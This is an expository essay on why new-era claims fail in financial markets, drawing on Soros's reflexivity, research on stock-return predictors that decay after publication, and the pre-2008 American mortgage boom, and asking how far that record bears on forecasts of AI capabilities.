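# Why new-era claims fail more often in financial markets than in physical technology, and what that means for AI forecasts

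## The argument and the terms it uses

"This time is different" is a stock phrase in finance for the belief that something new has suspended an old pattern. For example, people may believe that a new technology justifies share prices that would once have looked absurd, or that better risk management has made a crisis unlikely. A novelty claim is any claim that a past pattern no longer holds because something new has appeared. A new-era claim is a novelty claim about prices, returns or financial safety. New-era claims have a poor reputation. The investor John Templeton counted "this time is different" among the most costly phrases in investing, and the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used it ironically as the title of their 2009 history of financial crises.

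Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Nobody knows anything' and 'this time is different'*, set Templeton's warning and Reinhart and Rogoff's book against the idea that AI is an exception, and Rogoff, according to Oliver Wyman Forum's *Economist Sees Warning Signs Amid The Stock Market Rally* (2025), likened investors in an AI-fuelled share rally to those who had shrugged off a bubble in American housing. The record gives sceptics a short answer to a question that CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a policy institute's guide, lists among the commonest it meets: after so many cycles of technology hype, why should this one be different? Rogoff was talking about investors, though, and the step from share prices to what AI systems will be able to do is the one in dispute. A reply to the sceptics runs like this:

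1. New-era claims usually fail.
2. Part of the reason is that markets react to what people believe about them, so that acting on a claim can spoil it.
3. Physical technology has no such reaction. A machine works or does not work, whatever anyone has predicted about it.
4. So the financial record is weaker evidence against AI forecasts than it seems.

Forecasters would call this a dispute over a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and over its base rate, the share of those cases that turned out a given way. The sceptic compares AI forecasts with past "claims that this time is different" and so assigns them a high rate of failure. AI experts also have to choose a reference class, as do superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. The choice is difficult even for someone who cares only about share prices.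 *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, calls the analogy with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous", because AI differs from railways, dot-com firms and cryptocurrency in its supply chain, in how it makes money and in how deeply institutions have adopted it.

The word "usually" in the opening premise is imprecise. Lichtenberg describes the governments and investors that Reinhart and Rogoff studied as always wrong, but a history of crises collects claims that failed, and nobody can compute a base rate from failures alone. At least one new era in finance, the change in American dividend yields after 1958, lasted.

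The phrase "part of the reason" matters more to the conclusion than anything else in the list, since it doesn't specify how many new-era claims failed because people acted on them. If most did, little of the record applies to machines. If most were instead ordinary errors by people with money at stake and a good story, nearly all of it applies, since AI forecasters can make the same errors. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the AI forecasts in question are about what the technology will do, not what its makers' shares will be worth.

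We can partly test the reply against history. If it is right, new-era claims should fail most often where people's beliefs most affect the outcome, as with stock-trading rules that anyone can copy, and less often the closer their subject is to pure hardware.

### Soros's theory of reflexivity

The hedge-fund manager George Soros has spent decades studying how beliefs affect markets, and he restated his theory in a 2013 essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. He starts from two propositions. The first, which he calls fallibility, is that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly. The second, reflexivity, is that people change the situation by acting on their imperfect views, and the changed situation then changes those views.

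Soros says thinking has two functions. The cognitive function is to understand the world, and causation runs from the world to the mind. The manipulative function is to change the world to one's own advantage, and causation runs in the opposite direction. "It is raining" involves only the cognitive function. Nobody's belief affects the weather, so the belief can be checked against the weather. Saying "I love you" affects the listener, whose response may alter what the speaker feels, so making the statement can change whether it is true. Soros argues that when both functions operate together, neither can start from a fact that is independent of the other.

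In a share market the effect can be mechanical. Soros notes that a company can improve its earnings per share by issuing new shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company has 100 shares, earns $100 a year, or $1 a share, and would be sensibly priced at $10 a share. Enthusiasts bid the price up to $40. The company sells 25 new shares, raises $1,000 and puts the money into unremarkable projects that return 10 per cent, which adds $100 a year. It now earns $200 on 125 shares, or $1.60 each. If it had raised the same $1,000 at $10 a share, it would have 200 shares and still earn $1 on each. The 60 per cent growth in earnings per share came entirely from the high price, but to an outsider it seems to justify that price.

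Feedback between people's beliefs and the facts can be negative or positive. Negative feedback corrects errors by bringing the two closer together, and it can continue indefinitely. Under standard economic theory, markets should work this way. Positive feedback moves beliefs and facts further apart. It reinforces itself for a time, but has to stop when the gap becomes so large that the people who hold the beliefs notice it.

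According to Soros, every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about that trend. In the 1970s, international banks judged whether a country could repay its loans by ratios such as debt to GDP, and treated those ratios as objective measures. But the lending itself improved the ratios of countries like Brazil, which encouraged more lending. The United States raised interest rates in 1980, and the bubble burst in 1982. Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold an asset, magnifies both gains and losses. It also makes bubbles end abruptly, because when prices fall, borrowers have to sell, and their sales push prices down further. A bubble is harder to learn from than an ordinary mistake because the believers' own actions produce real, though temporary, evidence for their claim.

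Soros credits these ideas to the sociologist Robert Merton and to Karl Popper, his tutor at the London School of Economics. Merton wrote about self-fulfilling predictions, which become true because people act on them. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make depositors withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. Popper gave the name "Oedipus effect" to the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. He also gave an example of a self-defeating prediction, one that becomes false because people act on it. If a forecaster announces that shares will rise for three days and then fall, shareholders will sell on the third day, and the fall will come early.

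Soros argues that nature is different because thinking plays no causal part in it. People used their understanding of the physical world to create airplanes, he writes, but inventing the airplane did not change the laws of aerodynamics. This is the reply's premise about physical technology, but it applies only to the laws. A forecast cannot change whether a given design works, but it can change whether and when anyone tries it, because building things takes money, and money depends on belief. Many technologies follow a learning curve, a regular fall in unit cost as total production grows. Production grows only if somebody expects the product to sell, so a confident forecast of cheap solar panels can help to make them cheap. AI forecasts can affect their own outcomes in the same way. A belief that larger systems will be more capable attracts the funds to build them, and a collapse in share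 prices could cut those funds off.

Soros came to doubt the sharp line between physics and social science. In the essay, he concedes that biology and the study of animal societies lie between the two, and he asks, without answering, whether a computerized stock-trading program counts as a thinking participant. In a postscript, he wrote that an article by Eric Beinhocker and a workshop in October 2013 had persuaded him that researchers should study the whole spectrum of sciences rather than treat reflexivity as unique to the social sciences.

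The essay offers a mechanism and some striking cases, but it does not count how often belief undoes a claim that would otherwise have held. The reply to the sceptics depends on that count. Soros also admits that, by Popper's standard that a scientific theory must be refutable, his own account of markets is as pseudo-scientific as the economics he attacks.

### Four ways a new-era claim can go wrong

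People who say that a new-era claim failed may mean different things. Sometimes the claim was true and only the trade failed. Suppose every investor knows that a drug company has a treatment that will triple its profits. Nobody will sell the shares at the old price, so the price jumps at once, and anyone who buys after the jump earns only an ordinary return, even though the profits triple as expected. The news was "priced in", meaning that the share price already reflected it.

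In a similar case, the claim is true but the rewards go to people other than the investors. Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts*, calls AI a remarkable technology that may bring big economic payoffs, but doubts that the companies investing in it will capture enough of those payoffs to cover their spending. If he is right, their shareholders will lose money even though the technology works.

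Other claims describe a real pattern but become false once people act on them. Suppose a share has risen every Friday for years. Traders start to buy on Thursday and sell on Friday, which raises Thursday's price and lowers Friday's until the gap closes. This is arbitrage, trading that exploits a price gap or pattern and so shrinks it.

Belief can also change the facts underlying the price. Soros's simplest example is a property boom. Lenders assume that the value of a house does not depend on how freely they lend. But easy credit raises house prices, defaults fall as prices rise, and this encourages lenders to relax their standards. For a while, the belief that property loans are safe makes itself true. But credit is at its maximum by the height of the boom, and when prices turn, forced sales push them down further. In this case, people's belief in the claim causes the claim itself to fail,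 along with every trade that relied on it.

A claim can also fail because it was mistaken, and would have been even if nobody had traded on it. An analyst might assume that three good years show a permanent pattern, or a bank might put a bad estimate into its model. Pricing in, arbitrage and changed facts all work through the beliefs of other people in the market, so they are part of the feedback that the reply would subtract. Plain error doesn't depend on those beliefs, and an AI forecaster can make it as easily as a banker.

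Real episodes are hard to sort by cause. In the comments on *Markets are Anti-Inductive* (2009), a blog post by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader blamed the American mortgage losses of the time on bad models. Defaults had always been more correlated than the models assumed, this reader argued, and belief had not made them so. Another answered that companies which lose money on mortgage securities employ people who have mortgages, so one unlucky bet could set off a chain of defaults. Both may have happened. Anyone tallying failed new-era claims therefore has to judge how much each cause contributed to each failure, and people who favour the reply will be tempted to attribute a lot to feedback.

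### The coin contract

Induction is reasoning from past regularities to future ones, and Yudkowsky called markets anti-inductive because a regularity stops being profitable once everyone has noticed it. He illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in nine tosses. A scientist, he says, would put the chance of heads on the tenth toss at 10/11. That figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible bias was equally likely beforehand and gives the probability of another head after *s* heads in *n* tosses as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Averaged over all possible biases, the chance of nine heads in a row is 1/10 and the chance of ten in a row is 1/11, and dividing the second by the first gives 10/11. In finance, Yudkowsky says, if everyone else saw those nine heads too, the odds are probably back to fifty-fifty.

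Taken literally, this is wrong because the onlookers' beliefs don't affect the coin, as one reader pointed out. Yudkowsky added a postscript explaining that he had meant the coin as a humorous exaggeration, depicting a world in which physical systems behaved like market prices and heads stood for a rise.

The reader's correction makes a better example than the original. A contract that pays $1 if the tenth toss comes up heads should cost 10/11 of a dollar, or about $0.91, ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk. The buyer has ten chances in eleven of gaining about 9 cents and one chance in eleven of losing about 91 cents, so the expected profit is zero even though heads is a very good prediction.

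The same goes for changes in the price. Before the tenth toss, a contract on the eleventh also costs 10/11 of a dollar. If the tenth toss is heads, Laplace's rule gives 11/12 for the next one and the contract gains about 0.8 cents. If it is tails, the rule gives 10/12 and the contract loses about 7.6 cents. A gain is ten times as likely as a loss and a tenth of the size:

(10/11 × 11/12) + (1/11 × 10/12) = 10/11

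So the expected price after the toss equals the price before it. The price change is unpredictable even though the event is predictable. The economist Paul Samuelson proved the general form of this result in 1965.

If a long record showed that people who bought contracts on heads made no profit on average, that would be good evidence that the contracts were fairly priced, but no evidence that the coin was fair. Someone who pays 95 cents for the contract on heads pays too much, even though heads is a sound prediction. Templeton and Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who tells executives that there is no playbook for AI, can likewise both be right. Templeton was warning investors about what they pay, while the questions that matter most to Mollick are how good AI will get and how fast. Lichtenberg confuses whether a price is fair with whether a prediction is sound when he writes that they cannot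 both be right.

Markets differ less sharply from everything else than the coin example suggests, and other readers of Yudkowsky found exceptions on both sides. Some market patterns survive publicity. The prices of two shares of the same Google stock keep moving together even though everyone knows they do, because a pattern disappears only if there is a way to profit from it. The rough frequency of crashes might persist for the same reason. Outside markets, some patterns do weaken with use. When doctors use an antibiotic to exploit a weakness in a bacterium, resistance spreads and the weakness becomes rarer. Patterns erode when an opponent adapts, and markets are an extreme case because so many of the opponents are quick and well funded. Someone forecasting that an AI system will prove a particular theorem faces no such opponent. Someone forecasting the profits of the company that built the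 system has to account for its competitors, and someone betting on the company's shares also has to account for every other trader.

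## Stock-trading rules that weaken once published

Finance journals have published more than 200 rules for picking shares. Each paper shows the last month of data its authors used and the month it was published, so anyone can compare the rule's returns in the authors' data, between the end of that data and publication, and after publication. If the rule was a mistake, its returns should drop when the authors' data end, but if traders are competing away the profits, returns should drop when traders learn of the rule. Most of these papers don't make new-era claims in the strict sense, since they describe an old pattern that readers then expect to continue. But they offer an unusually good chance to measure how much of a financial claim's failure comes from people acting on it, which Soros's essay did not attempt.

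### How trading uses up a pattern

A return predictor is a fact about a company that investors can know today and that is associated with higher or lower returns on its shares later. One example is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently beaten the market to keep beating it for some months. Another is accruals, the profits a company has booked but not yet received in cash. Shares in companies with large accruals have tended to have poor returns.

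Researchers test a predictor with a long-short portfolio. They typically rank all shares by the predictor, buy the fifth with the best prospects and sell short the fifth with the worst, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Suppose the first group rises by 1.5 per cent in a month and the second by 0.9 per cent. The investor gains 1.5 per cent on the shares bought and loses 0.9 per cent on those sold short, for a net gain of 0.6 per cent. If the whole market had done ten percentage points worse, both groups would have fallen, but the net gain would still have been 0.6 per cent.

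Suppose some shares are worth $100 but trade at $95 because investors have overlooked something in the accounts, and the price takes a year to catch up. Someone who follows the rule earns $5 on $95, or 5.3 per cent. After a journal publishes the rule, funds buy the shares and push the price to $98. Anyone who buys after that earns $2 on $98, about 2 per cent. Short sellers similarly push down the price of overpriced shares. The finance professor David McLean gave Fortune (2012) this explanation of why published strategies become less profitable.

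Arbitrage should shrink a predictor's return without necessarily removing it, because trading costs money and a short seller loses if an overpriced share rises further. That risk kept many traders from betting against Internet shares in the late 1990s.

A predictor can also weaken when nobody trades on it. If researchers test 100 useless rules at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five will look good by chance, and they will write up those. Even a genuine rule tends to look better in the original data than it is, because journals favour striking results and luck helps to make a result striking. This problem is called data mining, and in the terms used for new-era claims it counts as plain error.

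The extra return may instead be fair pay for bearing a risk. In that case, publication should not change it, because investors who understand the risk will still want to be paid for it.

### McLean and Pontiff's estimate

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared these explanations across 97 predictors from 80 papers. They calculated each predictor's long-short returns over three periods: the original sample, which lasted 323 months on average; the roughly 56 months between the end of the sample and publication; and the months after publication, up to 2013. The average predictor earned 0.58 per cent a month in its original sample. In a regression that compared each predictor with its own earlier record, monthly returns were 0.15 percentage points (26 per cent) lower between sample and publication than in the original sample, and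 0.34 points (58 per cent) lower after publication. The tests ruled out both that publication had no effect and that the returns disappeared completely.

Luck in the original data stops raising returns once those data end, so the 26 per cent fall in returns between then and publication should include all of luck's contribution. It may include more, because academics circulate drafts and present them at conferences, so some traders know about a predictor years before the journal appears. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26 per cent as an upper bound on the effect of data mining. After publication the fall reaches 58 per cent, and they attribute the additional 32 points to investors who learned of the predictor from its publication. On this reading, feedback accounts for at least 32/58 of the decline, or 55 per cent. The share is higher if early readers of the drafts caused some of the first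 26 points.

The timing is consistent with publication weakening the rules. In the first twelve months after the original samples ended, returns were about as high as before, although any returns due to luck should have disappeared immediately. They then fell by more than 0.2 points, and in the third and fourth years after publication they were about 0.4 points below their original level. McLean and Pontiff warn against relying on these yearly figures because each is based on little data.

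There are also signs that traders began using the rules once they were published. Short sellers had always been somewhat more active in the shares that the rules marked as bad than in those marked as good, and after publication that difference roughly tripled. Trading volume in these shares rose too. The most telling change was in how the predictors moved together. Before publication, a predictor's returns rose and fell with those of other unpublished predictors and had no relation to those of published ones. Afterwards, they moved closely with the returns of published predictors and had almost no link to those of unpublished ones. This pattern is hard to explain by luck, but we would expect it if the same funds trade all the published strategies and move money in and out of them together.

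Predictors with higher original returns fell further. This is weaker evidence that traders go after the best opportunities than it first seems, because the best-looking rules are also the most likely to have been lucky. A predictor whose original return was one standard deviation above average lost an extra 0.22 percentage points a month after publication, but it had already lost an extra 0.21 before publication.

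After publication, returns also stayed higher for predictors that relied on shares that are costly to arbitrage, such as thinly traded ones or those with large price swings unrelated to the wider market. This fits the idea that mispricing lasts longer when it is costly to trade against. However, those predictors had higher returns before publication too, and by most of McLean and Pontiff's measures of cost, the fall in their returns did not reliably differ from that of other predictors.

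### How much of the decline was luck

To test whether a pattern was due to luck, researchers can look for it in data from before the original study's sample. Nobody in the 1930s could trade on a paper from the 1990s, so publication cannot explain why a pattern is missing from the earlier data. For *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns* (2017), Linnainmaa and Roberts assembled American accounting data back to 1926. They found that most accounting-based predictors are weaker both before and after the original sample, and reported in their conference slides that 78 per cent "disappear" in these periods. They concluded that most such predictors are probably products of data mining.

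That would leave much less for arbitrage to explain, but the early data are limited. Davies (2017) pointed out in *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns: Discussion* that they cover only 345 firms in 1925 and 721 by 1960, probably the larger ones. Patterns strongest in small companies would look weak in such a sample even if they were real, and a test with so few firms can easily miss a modest effect.

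Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, asked which trading rules weaken most after publication. They rebuilt 72 rules and kept the 60 that performed reasonably well in the original data. The Sharpe ratio of these rules (average return divided by volatility) fell by about 43 per cent after publication. They tried to predict the size of each rule's fall from features visible beforehand. Some features were signs of overfitting (tailoring a rule to accidents in the data), such as a formula with many steps or a good record that depends on a handful of observations. Others measured how easily arbitrageurs could trade the shares involved.

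The year of publication alone explained 30 per cent of the variation in how much the rules weakened, with later rules weakening more. Overfitting explained another 15 per cent. Ease of arbitrage explained 11 per cent on its own but only about 2 per cent after accounting for the other two. The effect of publication year could reflect either overfitting or arbitrage, since later researchers may have had to search harder for results and later traders may have exploited published rules faster.

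These percentages describe how the decline differed between rules, not shares of the average decline. If arbitrageurs cut every rule's return by exactly 30 per cent, ease of arbitrage would explain none of the differences, however much of the average fall the arbitrageurs had caused. Falck and colleagues concluded that both forces were at work, and acknowledged that they might have missed important measures of either. They also found that performance began to drop about a year and a half before publication, which may be too early for arbitrage to be the cause. But if the original results were luck, performance would be expected to drop as soon as the original data ended, and McLean and Pontiff's average gap of 56 months between that point and publication puts the drop some three years later.

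A more direct way to estimate luck uses the strength of the original results. The usual measure is the *t*-statistic, a predictor's average return divided by its standard error. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, write it as

*t* = *θ* + *Z*

where *θ* is the true return in units of standard error and *Z* is luck, with a variance of 1. Suppose the true values for researchers' ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*. The best estimate of the truth behind a given result is then

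(1 − 1/(1 + *σ*²)) × *t*

A small *σ* means that most good results are luck, and the formula shrinks them heavily. Published results are much too strong for *σ* to be small. Of the 207 predictors in Chen and Zimmermann's data, 74 have a *t*-statistic above 4, which chance alone produces about once in 16,000 attempts. To fit these results, *σ* has to be about 3, so the formula multiplies each result by 1 − 1/10. Luck has therefore inflated the average published return by about 10 per cent. Three teams with more elaborate models estimated 10 to 15 per cent.

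Predictors' returns eventually fall by about half. Chen and Zimmermann attribute about 12 percentage points of that fall to luck and the other 38, or 76 per cent of the decline, to a real fall in expected returns. They add that a predictor's return in one month has almost no relation to its return three months later, so the effect of luck should disappear within months, but the measured decline continues for about ten years.

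The calculation depends on an assumed curve for ideas that mostly were never published. McLean and Pontiff's method avoids that assumption but is less precise. Chen and Zimmermann put the margin of error around the 26 per cent figure at roughly 0 to 46 per cent. If luck accounted for 46 of the 58 points, only a fifth of the decline would be left to attribute to traders.

### Whether publication was the trigger

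If predictors weaken because investors read about them in journals, patterns that no journal has described should last longer. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) generated such patterns by having a computer form 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory about which ones should matter. For each published predictor, they took the roughly 6,000 ratios that had looked significant over the same years and tracked both groups after the sample ended. The published predictors kept 53 per cent of their original return, and the computer-generated ratios kept 51 per cent.

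This result counts against the claim that publication weakened the rules. It also counts against luck as the explanation, because patterns a computer picked blindly should owe the most to luck, yet half of their return survived. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also mined portfolios based on the letters in companies' stock-market symbols. Those letters are meaningless, and the best-performing portfolios earned about nothing afterwards.

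The calendar year seems to matter more than when a paper's sample ended or when the paper was published. Chen and colleagues took the themes that produced the strongest results between 1963 and 1980, almost all of which economists described only later. The themes' average return did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 it was about 40 per cent of its original level. Once the researchers allowed for a general drop in published predictors' returns after 2004, the end of the original sample made no measurable difference to predictors that had not been attributed to risk in the original papers.

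Electronic trading became cheap and fast in those years. McLean and Pontiff had tried to remove the effect of such changes by subtracting the average return of all their predictors each month. Returns were then down 31 per cent before publication and 53 per cent after it. Publication still has an effect, but its share of the total fall drops to 42 per cent. The effects of publication and cheap trading are hard to separate in any case, because the average predictor in their study was published in 2000, so most of the months after publication are from the same era.

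It matters little to the reply to the AI sceptics whether a fund found a pattern in its own database or read about it in a journal, because trading the pattern away is feedback in either case. The mined ratios overlap heavily with published themes, so traders may have weakened both at once. Evidence against feedback would be a pattern that faded for reasons unconnected with anyone exploiting it, for instance because the amateur investors whose mistakes created it had left the market. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) revisits an attempt to detect crowds of traders from the shape of falling returns and abandons that inference, because a decline alone does not reveal its cause.

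Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, followed 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They took this as a sign that the patterns mostly reflect real mispricing, and that barriers to trading protect it elsewhere. That would fit the view that arbitrageurs cause the decline, since they are most active in the United States. But barriers are a less convincing explanation in rich countries with large, open markets, where investors can read the published research as easily as Americans can.

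The newest figures, from Chen and Welch's *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), fit the same account. The paper compares the returns of about 200 predictors before and after the end of 2005. Across all shares, the median return fell from 0.48 per cent a month to 0.19, a 60 per cent drop. Without the smallest companies, it fell from 0.26 to 0.07, a 73 per cent drop, so the proportional loss was larger in the shares that are easier to trade. The remaining 0.07 per cent a month is about 1 per cent a year, too little to cover even small trading costs.

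Chen and Welch also applied the same kind of shrinkage formula to these larger companies after 2005. By that formula, about 90 per cent of a typical result in the original studies was real, but only 8 per cent was in the later data, because the predictors' results differed from one another hardly more than they would by chance. Chen and Welch conclude that the patterns were genuine and that investors have largely traded them away, helped by both publication and cheaper trading. Andrew Chen is an author of this study and of the two others that find luck played little part, and all three use much the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

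### The share left to arbitrage

McLean and Pontiff's own split has moved over time. An earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), covered 82 predictors and put the falls at about 10 and 35 per cent, which would leave traders with 71 per cent of the decline. The estimates that can be expressed in this way are as follows:

| Estimate | Total fall in returns | Part due to error | Remainder | Remainder as a share of the fall |
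|---|---|---|---|---|
| McLean and Pontiff, month-by-month averages removed | 53% | 31% | 22 points | 42% |
| McLean and Pontiff, main estimate | 58% | 26% | 32 points | 55% |
| McLean and Pontiff, 2013 draft | 35% | 10% | 25 points | 71% |
| Chen and Zimmermann | 50% | 12% | 38 points | 76% |

The main estimate, which attributes 55 per cent of the disappointment to feedback, is still a sensible central figure but no longer a minimum. Trading on early drafts would push the true share up, while any fading that arbitrageurs did not cause would push it down, because the estimate counts everything except luck as feedback. A range of about 40 to 75 per cent is easy to defend for American stocks, though sampling error makes the uncertainty wider. So even for rules that any fund can copy, where feedback should be strongest, between a quarter and three-fifths of the disappointment looks like ordinary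 error. Anyone who lowers the financial base rate of failure to correct for feedback has to leave that part in.

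## American mortgages before 2008

Investors who relied on a published trading rule lost a few tenths of a percentage point a month when it weakened. The new-era claim behind the American mortgage boom did far more damage because it was a claim about safety, and people relied on it when they borrowed. Lenders and investors believed that house prices would not fall nationwide. They also believed that mortgage losses in one region were largely unrelated to losses in another, so holding loans from all over the country was fairly safe. After 2006, prices fell in most of the country at once. Losses on subprime mortgages, mostly loans to people with past credit problems, set off the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

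### Debt and denied danger

*Causes of Financial Crises Past and Present* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2012) defines the "this time is different" syndrome as a firm belief that financial crises happen to other people, in other countries and at other times. People with the syndrome think that they have learned from past mistakes and that the old rules of valuation no longer apply. They attribute the current boom to sound fundamentals, reform, new technology and good policy, which earlier booms supposedly lacked. They are denying that they are in danger, which is different from claiming to know a profitable pattern in share prices.

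Reinhart and Rogoff's *This Time Is Different* (2009) brings together evidence from 66 countries on five continents over eight centuries. In the opening chapter, they define an inflation crisis as inflation of at least 20 per cent a year, and a currency crisis as a fall in the currency of at least 15 per cent a year. They date banking crises by events, because long records of bad loans or bank share prices rarely exist. The event can be a run that ends with a bank closing, merging or being taken over by the state, or the rescue of an important bank that is followed by other rescues. A government defaults when it misses a payment or reschedules its debt on terms worse for the lender.

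Reinhart and Rogoff's list of crises excludes house-price crashes, which they left for later research because long price records are so scarce. An episode therefore enters the list when a bank fails or a government misses a payment, whatever anyone had claimed beforehand. Readers can't use the list to find out how often people have said "house prices won't fall here" and been wrong. Like any list of crises, it also omits the claims that held.

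The episodes all involve borrowing. In a public talk in October 2009, transcribed as Reinhart, Rogoff and Myers (2009), *This Time Is Different*, Reinhart described the build-up of debt before crises as her and Rogoff's central finding. Rogoff added that much of the debt is short-term, so borrowers have to keep renewing it, which is cheap while lenders are confident but may be impossible if they lose confidence. Reinhart and Rogoff argue that weak supervision, fraud and short-sighted rating agencies make the cycle worse but don't cause it. They point out that "it is difficult to explain a cycle with a constant", and supervision may always have been poor.

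In *This Time is Different*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2008) also argue that the belief keeps coming back because a country's major defaults are usually years or decades apart, which creates the illusion that the danger has passed. France defaulted about every 30 years until 1800. Rich countries eventually stopped defaulting, but they continued to have banking crises.

Arbitrage played little part in the housing boom because betting against house prices is hard. If it had worked as it did on the trading rules, doubters would have bet against house prices and the boom would have been smaller. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) cites Robert Shiller's finding that repeated attempts to set up markets for such bets had failed to attract enough traders. Few people were therefore betting against those who acted on the belief that houses were safe, and for several years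 their actions made the belief look better.

### How belief in safety creates danger

Suppose a house is worth 100. A cautious lender offers 80, so the buyer puts in 20. A lender who is sure that prices won't fall might offer 95. If the price drops by 10 per cent, the owner who borrowed 80 still has equity of 10, while the owner who borrowed 95 owes 5 more than the house is worth. Selling a house in the United States also usually costs 6 per cent of the price in agent's commission alone.

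| House price | Loan of 80: equity | Loan of 80: left after selling | Loan of 95: equity | Loan of 95: left after selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 30 | 23.4 | 15 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 14 | 5 | −1 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.6 | −5 | −10.4 |

The second owner can't sell without a loss even if the price stays at 100. That matters only if the owner can't keep paying, for example after losing a job, divorcing or falling ill. An owner with equity can then repay the lender by selling the house or taking out a new loan, but one without equity may have to default. Mortgage analysts called this the "double trigger", because default usually takes both a personal misfortune and too little equity.

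Rising house prices therefore hide bad loans. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) cites a bank's report from April 2006 that compared American cities. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 per cent since the loans were made, 2 per cent of borrowers were behind on their payments, compared with 20 per cent in Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 per cent.

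That conclusion leads to more lending. A buyer with savings of 10 who has to put down 20 per cent can spend at most 50 on a house. At 5 per cent down, the limit is 200, if the buyer's income can support the loan or the lender doesn't check. Many buyers with higher limits bid up prices, which sets off the positive feedback that Soros described in property booms. When prices start to fall, the forced sales include houses that lenders have repossessed from owners without equity.

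Lenders are exposed in the same way as their customers. If a bank holds $100 of loans financed with $95 of borrowed money, a loss of $5 uses up all its own capital. Before 2008, banks also pooled thousands of mortgages and sold investors claims on the payments, called mortgage-backed securities. Many institutions therefore held claims on similar loans, and when one had to sell, the value of the others' holdings fell too. The economist Nicholas Souleles, commenting on Gerardi and colleagues' paper, added that the financial crisis then hurt the mortgage market in turn by raising unemployment and pushing house prices still lower.

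The economist Hyman Minsky had described the general process long before. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, divides borrowers into three groups according to how they can meet their debts. Take a firm that owes 100 at 6 per cent interest and has to repay 5 of the loan this year:

- If it earns 14 a year, it can pay both the interest and the repayment. Minsky calls this hedge finance.
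- If it earns 7, it can pay the interest but has to borrow again to make the repayment. This is speculative finance.
- If it earns 4, it can't even pay the interest, so its debt grows unless it sells something. This is Ponzi finance, named after a swindler who paid early investors with money from later ones.

If interest rates rise to 8 per cent, the firm earning 7 joins the last group, although nothing about its business has changed. It may have to sell assets to raise cash. When many firms do this at once, asset prices can collapse.

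According to Minsky, an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to be stable, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify any disturbance. He adds that long prosperity moves an economy from the first state to the second, even without an outside shock. Bankers are "merchants of debt" who profit by finding new ways to lend, and after years in which nearly everyone has repaid, a large margin of safety looks wasteful. The theory doesn't predict when a crisis will come, and Minsky doesn't test it in this short paper.

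American mortgages fit the theory quite well. Between 1978 and 2004, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top grade, AAA, to 6,137 mortgage-backed securities, and only 0.07 per cent of them had defaulted. Many subprime loans had a fixed rate for two years, followed by a much higher floating rate. Some borrowers could afford such a loan only if they refinanced before the rate changed, which required the house to have gained value. But Gerardi and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of defaults on these loans came long before the rate changed, so the jump in payments can't have been the main cause. Falling house prices had already stopped borrowers from refinancing.

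### What the analysts predicted

On another reading of the crisis, the people pricing mortgages made a plain mistake. Gerardi and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, looked for the mistake by splitting the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

Here *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. The first factor on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how fast prices change. An analyst could have underestimated either.

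Gerardi and colleagues first asked what someone could have worked out in early 2005. Subprime loans barely existed before 1998, and house prices had mostly risen since, so the industry's data contained almost no falls. They fitted standard default models to data from 2004 and earlier, then gave the models the house prices that actually followed. For subprime buyers in Massachusetts, a model fitted to 2000–04 data accounted for about 85 per cent of foreclosures by the end of 2007 on loans made in 2004, and about 63 per cent on loans made in 2005. Someone who had known where house prices were going could therefore have predicted much of the disaster. Some of the remainder may reflect a decline in lending standards that the data don't show. The changes in standards that the data do show explain only part of the rise in defaults, because the average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than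 the riskiest category of loans made in 2004.

They then read what analysts at five large investment banks had written at the time. A report from August 2005 considered five possible paths for house prices:

| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% |
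| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% |

In the meltdown scenario, prices would fall by about 14 per cent over three years, and the analysts calculated that investors would lose 17.1 per cent of the money lent. Prices actually fell slightly more than that over those three years, and by late 2008 estimates of the eventual losses on comparable loans ranged from 17 to 22 per cent. Gerardi and colleagues concealed the bank's name, but *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) identified it as Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 turned the crisis into a panic. Lehman's analysts expected heavy losses even if prices merely stopped rising. An extract from the 2012 paper on Econlib (2013) gives the loss in that pessimistic scenario as 11.1 per cent.

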